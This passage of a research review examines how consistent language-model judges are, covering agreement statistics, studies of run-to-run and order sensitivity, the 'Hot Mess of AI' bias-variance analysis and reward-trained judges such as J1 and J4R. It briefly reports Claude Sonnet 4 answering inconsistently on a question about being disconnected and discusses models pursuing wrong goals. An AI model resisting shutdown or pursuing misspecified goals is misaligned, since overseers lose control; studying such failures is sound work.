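Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) lists hardware and system design among the causes of instability found in earlier research. In *Represented but misread*, the same model's scores on two types of graphics chip differed by at most 0.10 in log-odds and had a correlation above 0.998. A difference that small can flip only a nearly tied verdict, though in a long chain of reasoning one changed word may change the reasoning that follows. The simplest precaution is to run all versions of the model on the same hardware, in mixed order. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so models with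 open weights are safer to use.

Suppose a judge follows a weighted sum of the cues perfectly but gives only a yes-or-no verdict, answering yes when the sum is above a threshold. If the sum has a bell-shaped distribution and the judge answers yes half the time, R_s is 0.80, not 1. If training makes the judge stricter, so that it answers yes 10% of the time, R_s falls to 0.58, even though its use of the cues and its consistency haven't changed.

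Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes, suits yes-or-no verdicts better than linear regression does. In *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*, Hamm and Yang compared the two, along with methods that use the judge's confidence, on nurses' judgments of whether emergency patients were at risk. In a 2022 Brunswik Society newsletter, they describe the advantages as rather small in practice.

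With a language model, it is often better to record a graded measure. *Represented but misread* used the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers, and excluded conditions from its main comparisons when a model put less than 30% of its probability on those answers. If a model reasons before answering, its final probabilities mostly reflect the reasoning it has already written, so the share of yes verdicts over several full runs is more informative.

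**Correlated cues.** When a useless cue correlates with a useful one, reliance on the useless cue can go unnoticed, as with the grader who counted length. Correlation also makes the fitted weights less precise. Their sampling variance is about five times as large when two cues correlate at 0.9 as when they are uncorrelated. An analyst can remove the correlation by constructing the cases. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) varies a source's past reliability, the quality of its current evidence and the independence of that evidence so that all eight combinations occur equally often.

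However, some combinations may be rare or odd in real life, and a judge's results on them don't show how well it does on ordinary cases. Brunswik wanted researchers to sample cases as they occur in the world, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that many later studies failed to do this. Using both a natural test set and a crossed one solves most of this problem. If a model relies on a cue only because it occurred alongside a better one in training, that reliance should lower G mainly in the crossed set.

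**Estimating G when R_s is low.** Errors in a judge's fitted weights pull the estimate of G towards zero, and these errors grow as the judgments get noisier. For a judge with perfect weights, ten unrelated cues and 100 cases, the estimated G will be about 0.99 if R_s is 0.90, but about 0.88 if R_s is 0.50, even if the analyst knows the criterion's weights exactly. So training that only made a model more erratic would also appear to have damaged its knowledge.

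This could easily produce a false finding that training lowers both. When the cause is noise, averaging many judgments before fitting the weights removes most of the problem. When R_s is low because the model consistently follows a nonlinear rule, averaging doesn't help, and the analyst needs more cases or better cues. As a check, the analyst can add artificial noise to the steadier model's judgments until the two versions have the same R_s, and then compare their values of G.

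### What agreement statistics capture

Researchers measure the repeatability of language-model judges with several statistics, which can give very different values for the same data. Exact agreement is the share of cases that get identical judgments. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in judgments that comes from differences between cases. One version ignores a constant offset between runs or wordings, and another counts it as disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within cases with the disagreement expected from pairing judgments at random. It can handle missing judgments and any number of raters.

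Two hypothetical judges grade the same essays. The careless judge fails a random 5% of them each time. The shifted judge's scores have a standard deviation of one point, and a second wording of the instructions adds exactly one point to every score.

| Statistic | Careless judge, two runs | Shifted judge, two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.905 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0 | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, ignoring offsets | 0 | 1.00 |
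| Intraclass correlation, counting offsets | 0 | 0.67 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores | 0 | 0.60 |

The careless judge has high exact agreement because it passes almost every essay both times. Exact agreement is most misleading for judges that give nearly everything the same score. A model that gives every essay a 7 has perfect exact agreement, but its correlation is undefined because its scores don't vary. Similarly, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* marks the variation as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers, so that a model that refuses to answer doesn't count as perfectly stable.

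Correlations and alpha have the opposite weakness, because they depend on how much the cases differ. In the earlier example, the steady variance is 0.75 and the noise variance is 0.25. If the analyst chose more similar essays, and this halved the standard deviation of the steady part of the scores, its variance would fall to about 0.19. Repeatability would then drop from 0.75 to 0.43, even with the same noise.

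*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a related statistic, a coefficient for whether the items on a checklist rank answers consistently, can depend heavily on how varied the answers are. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of the items wrong. The coefficient was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. In simulations at the same error rate, making the answers more varied raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends also computing any such coefficient on the correct verdicts, which gives the value a perfect judge would get on those cases.

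The intraclass correlation of a single judgment, ignoring offsets, is the right measure for splitting R_s. Some studies instead report the correlation for an average of several judgments, which would raise 0.75 to 0.97 with ten judgments per case. Exact agreement doesn't fit into the formula, but it is easy to understand and useful alongside the other measures. The spread of the scores and the typical gap between two runs, both in points, are also worth reporting because more extreme scores can raise a correlation by themselves, as in the human experiments.

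None of these statistics can detect wrong weights like Maria's. In Tiwari's study, two judge models gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% and 92.3% of the responses, yet their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with human ratings.

### An experiment that could decide between the hypotheses

To attribute a change in judgment to outcome-only reward, an experimenter needs to train copies of one base model in different ways on the same cases. The task should be noisy, since the harm to people's consistency appeared in noisy tasks. For example, a program could write descriptions of loan applicants with five cues each, and set the criterion to a weighted sum of the cues plus enough noise to make R_e about 0.8. One useless cue should correlate with a valid one in the training cases but not in the test cases.

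| Group | What the model receives | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reward | 1 if its verdict matches the noisy label, otherwise 0 | The training in question |
| Outcome plus cue-level feedback | The same reward, plus a bonus for weighing individual cues correctly | Whether missing information about cues does the harm |
| Supervised labels | The same noisy labels to imitate | The effect of reward rather than of the labels |
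| Random reward | 1 or 0 at random, equally often on average | The effect of the training algorithm alone |
| No training | Nothing | The starting point |

The bonus for cue-level feedback should depend on the model's judgments rather than its written reasons, which may have little to do with those judgments. For example, the model could be shown two versions of a case that differ in a single cue and rewarded when its scores differ by about as much as that cue should change them. A sixth group that received only this bonus would reproduce the best design from the human studies, in which some people had information about the cues and never saw outcomes.

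A model that imitates its labels well also reproduces their noise, so the supervised group may well be less consistent than the outcome-only group. That would not refute the hypothesis that training on outcomes harms consistency. Comparing the outcome-only group with the groups that receive cue-level feedback would parallel the human finding more closely.

*Represented but misread* comes close to part of this design. It fine-tuned one base model under five conditions, using the same 20,000 conversations in each and varying only a small set of added judgments. The variants included correct, stereotyped and random labels, and the main comparisons used three seeds. But all the training was supervised, so the study cannot isolate an effect of reward.

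A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the cases. Each group needs several seeds, because with only one model per group, an accident of label noise could look like an effect of the training method. Three seeds give only a rough idea of how much the models differ. If the results follow a bell-shaped distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate with three models, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Testing more cases helps only to a limited extent, because a change in one weight shifts the judgments of all the cases together.

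The groups can be compared at equal computing power or at equal accuracy. The first comparison shows what each kind of training does with the same amount of computation, but if one group learns faster, its G and R_s may both be higher simply because it is further along. Comparing the groups at equal accuracy removes that difference. However, when C is close to zero and the test cases are the same, equal achievement means equal G·R_s, so a group with a lower R_s must have a higher G. This comparison can show how the accuracy is made up, as with Tom and Maria, but not whether training did any overall harm. The experimenter should therefore save copies of each model throughout training and make both comparisons, using separate cases to choose the copies with equal accuracy. The untrained and random-reward groups will probably never reach the others' accuracy, so they can be compared with them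 only at equal computing power.

The table shows the pattern each hypothesis predicts for the outcome-only group. It adds a fifth hypothesis to the original four, that noisy labels leave each trained model with its own wrong weights. Agreement between seeds means the correlation between the average judgments of models from different training runs.

| Hypothesis | G | Repeatability | Agreement between seeds |
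|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers control; matching holds or improves | As high as with cue-level feedback, or nearly | Lower than with cue-level feedback | High, once averaging removes each model's noise |
| Lowers matching; control holds | Lower than before training, especially on crossed cases | Unchanged | High if all the models learn the same misleading cue |
| Lowers both | Lower than before training, even after averaging many judgments | Lower than before training | Probably lower |
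| Raises control; matching stays wrong | About the same as before training | Higher than before training | High, because the models keep the weights they started with |
| Fixes different errors in each model | Lower in each model than in the average of all the seeds | High within each model | Low |

The table's measure of repeatability should also test changes in wording and answer order, since training can make a model more consistent on identical inputs without making it more consistent across paraphrases.

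Averaging the judgments of all the models in a group separates shared errors from accidental ones. If ten models each have a G of about 0.87 and their averaged judgments have a G of 0.98, the training signal was sound on the whole and each run made slightly different errors. Training on more cases might fix those errors. If the averaged judgments also have a G of 0.87, all the models have learned the same wrong weights, and more runs with new seeds won't help.

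## How inconsistent are language models' judgments?

General-purpose models can be very inconsistent judges, but how inconsistent they are depends heavily on the task, the instructions and what the experimenter changes between runs. When a model explains its reasons before choosing between two chatbot answers, repeating the same request can change its choice in a fifth of cases or more. In other set-ups, models give almost the same judgments every time, but those judgments are still badly wrong.

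### Repeating the identical request

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave each of three judge models the same cases three times, with the same prompt and settings. The table covers two tasks. In MT-Bench, two chatbots answer the same user in two-turn conversations, and the judge picks the better chatbot or declares a tie. In SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with the article it summarizes. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

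| Judge | Chatbot conversations | Consistency of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Qwen3 was the most repeatable judge, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the conversations. Average agreement between pairs of runs was therefore at most 74%. Alpha between different people rating the same conversations was 0.48, so Qwen3's verdicts were only a little more consistent across runs than people's ratings were with each other.

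All three judges did better on SummaC, where the question is narrower. On a third task, rating summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were highly repeatable for coherence and factual consistency but very unreliable for fluency. Alpha falls when the cases are similar, so the fluency result may partly be because most of the summaries were about equally fluent. Either way, a model's repeatability varies with the question.

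Averaging helps if the errors in different runs are independent. If single runs have an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k runs has a reliability of

k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A judge with a correlation of 0.75 for one run would reach 0.94 with five. If we treat the alphas for chatbot conversations as such correlations, Qwen3 would need four runs to reach 0.8, a common standard for good agreement, and Llama would need twelve.

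Adding up the verdicts on a long checklist does some of this averaging within a single run. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged plans for an asteroid-mining mission on 26 true-or-false criteria and added up the results. If each verdict had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the total would have a random error of only about 1.5 points. That is small compared with the rise in average score the paper reports, from 9.3 to 17.2 over two years of models. But a developer checking one particular criterion would still face a 10% chance of a wrong verdict.

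Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that taking a majority vote over three runs improved accuracy on SummaC, from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3. Most of the errors remained. Voting over three runs removes only part of the random variation between runs, so these gains don't show how much of the remaining error was systematic.

The obvious alternative is to turn off random sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier concluded that this hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weak, because accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in an average sampled run, which is within one standard deviation of the sampled runs for every judge. Majority voting more clearly beat unsampled verdicts, by 1.4 to 3.0 points. Turning off sampling hides the variation between runs without averaging it out, because the model follows a single line of reasoning,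 which may not lead to the verdict it would give most often.

### Steady totals and unsteady verdicts

A benchmark score can be repeatable even when the individual verdicts behind it are not. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) showed this with Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 compared fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini in both orders, and the average of the two verdicts decided whether the prompt counted as a win, a loss or a tie. Yorke completed all the runs on the same day, using one fixed version of the judge at temperature zero.

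In three runs with the standard instructions, GPT-4.1 mini's overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, a spread of only 1.2 points. Yet the outcome changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts between any two runs. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so most of the changes cancelled out. If 105 prompts each moved 25 points in a random direction on a 100-point scale, the benchmark average would typically move by only about half a point.

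Even so, a small change can affect a model's rank when many models have similar scores. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs when scored against 27 other models by Arena-Hard's own method.

The 21.2% figure overstates how erratic the judge was. Only 2.0% of prompts changed from a win for one model to a win for the other, and the other changes were into or out of a tie. Outcomes also changed more often on close calls. They changed on 43% of prompts that had been tied in a separate run, but on only about 5% of those with the two largest margins. Yorke deliberately chose two models of similar strength on this benchmark, which probably produced more close calls than usual.

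Yorke then told the judge to put accuracy ahead of helpfulness, and outcomes differed from those under the standard instructions on 26.9% of prompts. Repeating either version unchanged altered about 20% of outcomes, so the new instructions added only 6.7 points. Similarly, if an experimenter compares a model before and after training by running each version once, some of the apparent effect of training will be run-to-run variation in its judgments.

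### Verdicts with and without reasons

Asking GPT-4.1 for only a verdict made its judgments much more repeatable. Identical reruns changed 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes in the four set-ups where it gave only the verdict, compared with 17.7% to 21.2% in the four where it had to reason first.

Small differences between runs remain even at temperature zero, and they can grow as a model writes out its reasoning. They have little chance to grow when the model gives only a one-label verdict.

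However, with the standard criteria, the verdict-only version dropped both the reasoning requirement and the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4.1 points. Almost none of Yorke's prompts had a known correct verdict, so we can't tell from the study whether the more consistent judge was also more accurate.

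### Decoding settings and answer order

The studies used different methods to select the words in the judge's output, which explains some of the differences in repeatability. The table gives the share of cases in which the judgment changed when the experimenter repeated the identical request.

| Study | Judges | Random sampling | Cases that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3 (32B) | On | 39% over three runs |
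| Yorke, reasons first | GPT-4.1 | Temperature zero | 18–21% between two runs |
| Yorke, verdict only | GPT-4.1 | Temperature zero | 2–7% between two runs |
| Tiwari | Llama 3 (8B), Qwen2.5 (7B) | Not stated | 3% and 8% over three runs |
| Shaik and colleagues | Four small models | Off | 0% between two runs |

These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks and numbers of runs differ, and Tiwari counted changes in a score from 0 to 100 rather than in a preference. Other research fits the pattern. Yorke cites a study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty in which judges running on the researchers' own machines did not vary at temperature zero but varied substantially at higher temperatures. In another study, Ayyagari reran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found that 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed, again mostly on close calls.

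Shaik and colleagues found zero because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, and kept everything else the same. Their result doesn't show how often these judges' verdicts would change with sampling turned on. It is a clean baseline for the effect of answer order, though, because random sampling can't have caused any of the changes after the answers were swapped.

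On the same 100 pairs, swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts. On a larger set of 534 difficult pairs, it changed between 31% of verdicts for Qwen3-4B and 50% for Qwen3-1.7B. A judge that always chose the first answer would change every verdict. One that chose at random would change half, so Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, was no more consistent than random choice. The rates were lower on conversations from MT-Bench, at 17% to 38%.

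These changes were partly predictable. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each judge's internal activations just before its first verdict, to predict whether the verdict would change when the judge saw the answers in the other order. Given one pair whose verdict would change and one whose verdict wouldn't, the classifier correctly identified which was which 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. It did better than a classifier that used the judge's stated confidence, the answers' lengths and other simple clues. Sensitivity to order is therefore partly a repeatable response to particular cases.

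### Steady judges that are wrong

Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that agree removes this inconsistency, but the remaining verdicts can still be wrong. On the 534 difficult pairs, which had reference verdicts, the four judges were wrong on 31% to 40% of the pairs where order made no difference.

Tiwari, described in the section on measurement, gives a more extreme example. Two judges, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, each gave the same score in all three runs for more than 90% of responses, but their scores correlated weakly with people's. Llama 3 was more repeatable than Qwen2.5 but less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored responses 23.0 points too high on average, while Qwen2.5 scored them 9.5 points too high.

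Averaging more runs would not have brought Llama 3's scores much closer to the human scores. Its scores for the same response typically varied by about 0.3 points, but they differed from the human score by an average of 27.7 points. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the gap either, since the nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other.

Subtracting the offsets would make the scores more accurate but leave the weak correlations unchanged. The correlations could be weak because the judges weighted cues wrongly or failed to recognize relevant qualities. Tiwari found that response length explained little of the disagreement, while the subject mattered much more. Llama 3's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human scores on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics. The two judges also agreed with each other (0.53) more than either agreed with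 people (0.28 and 0.34), which suggests that they shared some mistakes. All the responses came from GPT-2, a very small, old model, so the results may not apply to the answers judges usually score.

### Error-incoherence

Repeatability measures how much a judge's answers vary, and accuracy how often they are right. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) combined the two by asking how much of a model's error comes from variation. They wanted to know whether future AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, like a "hot mess".

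They ran a fixed model many times on each question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much individual answers differ from the average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes exactly the same errors every time, to 1, when its errors average out completely.

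Consider one of their coding measures. A model writes a program, and a unit test checks one thing that the program should do. Suppose the program passes the test in a share p of runs, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate. This has an odd consequence when a model improves:

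| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 60% | 90% |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Chance that two runs give the same result | 52% | 82% |

The variance has fallen by more than half, so the model is far more repeatable, but its error-incoherence has risen because bias fell even faster. A study that reported only error-incoherence before and after training could therefore mislead readers into thinking that training had made the model more erratic.

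Error-incoherence is more informative for comparing models with the same accuracy. A model that fails each test in 10% of runs has a pass rate of 90% and an error-incoherence of 0.90. A model that always fails the same 10% of tests and always passes the rest has the same pass rate but an error-incoherence of zero.

The two teachers differ in the same way. If Tom's and Maria's marks have the same average and spread as the panel's, and all their scatter is random, each teacher has a mean squared error of 0.80, in units of the variance of the panel's marks. Scatter contributes 0.51 to Tom's error and 0.10 to Maria's, so error-incoherence is 0.64 for Tom and 0.12 for Maria.

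However, "bias" in this decomposition includes not only wrong weights but also constant offsets and any mistakes that a consistent but complicated rule produces. It also includes noise in the criterion, because Hägele and colleagues assumed that the correct answers contain no noise. That is reasonable for their tasks, but not for tasks like those in the human experiments, where outcomes are partly random. Even a judge that always gave the best possible prediction would make some errors in such a task, and all of that error would count as bias.

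### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (fixing problems in real software) and a set of questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each set three times, so the variance on those tasks comes from both the change of examples and random sampling.

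Across all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. When asked a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every run. The researchers chose this example because it had one of the highest variances in the set.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty is an obvious explanation for the rise in error-incoherence. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that the result was trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are variance, but the arithmetic above doesn't support this. If every test has the same pass rate, lowering that rate lowers error-incoherence. The observed rise therefore requires errors on harder questions to be more scattered, relative to their number, than errors on easier ones. That isn't inevitable, but it is plausible,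 since a model may get an easy question wrong because of one fixed misconception and a hard one wrong in many different ways.

Hägele and colleagues held difficulty constant by splitting the answers to each question at that question's median reasoning length. Answers with longer reasoning had similar accuracy to those with shorter reasoning but substantially higher error-incoherence. They found the same on SWE-bench, using the number of actions instead of reasoning length.

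This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes scatter. The LessWrong post *Another Short Critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess Paper* suggests that for many questions, only a few answers can be justified briefly, but more can be justified at length. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. In another of the Hot Mess paper's experiments, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer. This also counts against a simple causal explanation. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a sign than a cause of a model's difficulty settling on an answer.

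*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, another LessWrong post, proposes that models often lose track of important information they read earlier. It distinguishes this from failing to look for information and from having the wrong values. A model acting as a judge, for example, might prioritize accuracy but, after a long discussion of style, lose track of an error in one answer. The post suggests repeating the relevant information just before the model decides and checking whether the failure disappears. This would be a good test of control because it changes how easily the model can use a cue without giving it new information, but the post reports no results.

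### Do larger models make more consistent errors?

The evidence on how model size affects consistency is mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest questions.

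Two other pieces of evidence in the paper suggest more clearly that larger or more intelligent systems are less coherent, but neither is much evidence about judgment. In one, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance. But these models used greedy decoding, so the variance came from 4,096 different starting points and not from repeated runs on the same input. In the other, a survey, five people ranked 60 entities (people, animals, organizations and AI models) by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. The survey measured people's opinions, not whether any of these entities repeats its errors.

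RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" Paper Overstates Its Case*, objected that the paper's abstract emphasized the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, when most experiments showed no change or the opposite. In Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also argued that the word "incoherence" was misleading. A model with tiny errors would count as highly incoherent if nearly all of its error came from variance, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

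Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model and apologized for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post, but defended the measure as a description of how models fail, not how often. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that the experiments do not show that greater intelligence consistently makes errors more coherent. Another reply on the authors' behalf, posted under RobertM's critique, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the subject and acknowledged that they had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether a model's errors within one answer are related. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and coherence "inconsistent" and describe the result on long tasks as their most robust finding.

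RobertM's objection to the name is right, and it matters for anyone using the paper as evidence about training. The table of pass rates shows that a model can become more accurate, more repeatable and more "incoherent" at once. Sohl-Dickstein is also right that it is worth knowing how error divides into bias and variance, because the split determines whether averaging will help. The practical solution is to report bias and variance separately as well as their ratio.

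### What averaging does to the ratio

Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging the model's probabilities for the options across groups of up to 32 answers. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. For example, if a model has a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, its error-incoherence is 0.80. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.04 and the error-incoherence to 0.50. Averaging sixteen cuts them to 0.01 and 0.20, so bias makes up 80% of the remaining error.

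A judge can use this remedy easily, since a verdict has no effect until someone acts on it. An agent that sends emails or deletes files often can't use it, because the agent can't undo one attempt before making the next.

Hägele and colleagues also distinguished two sources of bias. A model may depart from its training objective, or that objective may differ from what its developers wanted. They thought the second source was negligible in their tasks, which have well-defined correct answers. But they worry that it will eventually dominate where the objective is badly specified, as better models reduce both variance and bias from the first source. If a judge were trained on labels that favour longer answers, averaging its repeated judgments would help less as it learned the labels better.

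### Why these comparisons can't isolate the reward

In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, the two reasoning models were more repeatable than Llama 3.1, an ordinary instruction-following model. This difference may not be an effect of outcome-only reward, because the models come from different families and also differ in size and training data. The distilled DeepSeek model is a particularly poor test because DeepSeek made it by supervised fine-tuning on R1's outputs, not by training it with an outcome reward.

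*The Hot Mess of AI* comes closer in one respect, since Hägele and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3. But they compared the versions' accuracy, not how much of the error was variance. They also scored the base and instruction-tuned versions from the probabilities of the possible answers and let only the reasoning version write out its thoughts. Even if they had compared variance, a difference could have come from the answer format or from any of several stages of training.

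Yorke found that GPT-4.1's verdicts were much less repeatable when it reasoned before answering, and developers usually train reasoning models to write at length before they answer. Outcome-only reward could therefore make a model's verdicts steadier in any given answer format and still leave the finished model less repeatable than one that gives its verdict immediately. None of these studies can separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the format, because none varies the reward while keeping the starting model, training cases and answer format the same.

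## What happens to judges trained only on correct verdicts?

In the published before-and-after comparisons, judges trained only on correct verdicts became more consistent, but the comparisons measured only whether a judge sticks to its choice when two answers swap places. These judges seem weakest on tasks where it is hard to say what makes an answer good. This suggests they weigh cues badly, though none of the studies fitted the lens model to its judges.

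### How the training works

A judge trained only on verdicts compares two answers, writes out its reasoning and earns a reward only if its verdict matches the label. This form of reinforcement learning needs only the labels, while other ways of training a judge usually need more material. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization use judgments written by a teacher model, which the developer sorts into correct and incorrect ones.

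The labels are often quite reliable, because a developer can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or deliberately produce a bad answer. People became less consistent in tasks with very noisy outcomes, so experiments with such clean labels are a weak test of the hypothesis.

### Correctness and consistency rewards in J1

Two groups published suitable comparisons in May 2025. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges from Meta's Llama models on 22,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse. About 17,000 pairs came from real chatbot requests, and a language model produced the worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version. The other 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, and the worse answer had the wrong result.

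The researchers trained several versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge. Two versions earned a reward for each correct verdict. One saw each pair of answers in a single random order, and the other saw it in both orders. A third version earned a reward only if it picked the better answer in both orders. The table gives results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The first and third columns of figures are calculated from the published accuracies.

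| Judge | Right in a single order | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changed verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 21.4% | 44.1% |
| Correctness reward, one order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 22.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness reward, both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 21.5% | 36.8% |
| Reward only if right in both orders | 58.3% | 43.9% | 27.3% | 28.7% |

(The last three columns don't always add up to 100%, probably because the judge sometimes gave no valid verdict.)

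Rewarding only correct verdicts made the judge more accurate and less sensitive to order. On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, the share of verdicts that changed with the order also fell, from 37.4% to 32.9% after training with one order and to 27.7% after training with both. These results are the opposite of what the human-inspired hypothesis predicts, but each comes from a single trained model.

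On PPE Correctness, the consistency reward much further reduced how often the verdict changed with the order of the responses. It did not make the judge more accurate when it read a pair only once, because about half of the additional consistent verdicts were wrong. Compared with the judge that saw both orders and was rewarded for each correct verdict, the judge trained with the consistency reward was right in both orders on 4.8 percentage points more of the pairs and wrong in both on 5.8 points more.

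Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, so the order of the answers can't affect its scores. They rewarded it for giving the better answer the higher score. This judge ranked 53.8% of the pairs correctly and gave equal scores in 9.4%. With ties counted as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, practically the same as the pairwise judges', so completely removing the effect of order barely changed accuracy.

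These tests don't measure repeatability, because Whitehouse and colleagues used greedy decoding, so an identical request would almost always have produced the same verdict. In another test, they sampled 32 verdicts for each pair and took the majority. This raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.2% to 61.9% for the 8B judge and from 72.9% to 73.7% for a 70B judge trained the same way. Random variation therefore seems to explain little of the trained judges' error. There is no matching figure for the untrained models, so we can't tell whether training reduced the variation.

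### Order-invariant training in J4R

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, started from CompassJudger-7B, which its developers had already trained as a judge. They built about 10,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to mathematics problems and logical reading questions. Their judges earned 1 point for a correct verdict, and gained or lost half a point depending on whether they followed the output format.

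The researchers compared plain GRPO with a version designed to make the judge ignore order. In this version, the judge attempts each pair 16 times in each order. Each attempt's advantage has two parts, one from comparing it with the other attempts in the same order and one from comparing it with all 32. They also trained judges by supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, using judgments written by a larger Llama model.

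The table gives results on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs that the researchers built. If a judge picks a different response when the order of a pair is swapped, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. A judge's accuracy in a single order is therefore the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the share on which its pick changes.

| Training | JudgeBench: same answer in both orders | Right in both | Right in a single order | ReasoningJudgeBench: same answer in both orders | Right in both | Right in a single order |
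|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CompassJudger-7B) | 68.9% | 49.1% | 64.7% | 68.6% | 37.7% | 53.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.9% | 42.9% | 61.4% | 57.1% | 33.0% | 54.4% |
| Preference optimization | 68.3% | 46.6% | 62.4% | 69.7% | 38.8% | 54.0% |
| Correctness reward, one order | 73.4% | 52.0% | 65.3% | 75.5% | 41.3% | 53.6% |
| Correctness reward, both orders, twice the training | 77.7% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 78.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% |
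| Order-invariant GRPO | 81.1% | 56.9% | 66.3% | 80.5% | 45.0% | 54.8% |

Xu and colleagues counted a judge as correct only if it was right in both orders. By that standard, order-invariant training raised accuracy by more than 7 points on each benchmark. Accuracy in a single order rose by only about 1.5 points, so most of the improvement was in consistency.

The same is true of the plain correctness reward, which raised order consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench by 6.9 points but single-order accuracy by only 0.2. Training made the judge's verdict change less often when the solutions were reordered, but the judge was barely better than a coin flip at recognizing the correct solution both before and after. Of the four hypotheses at the start, this looks most like the one in which training raises control and leaves matching wrong.

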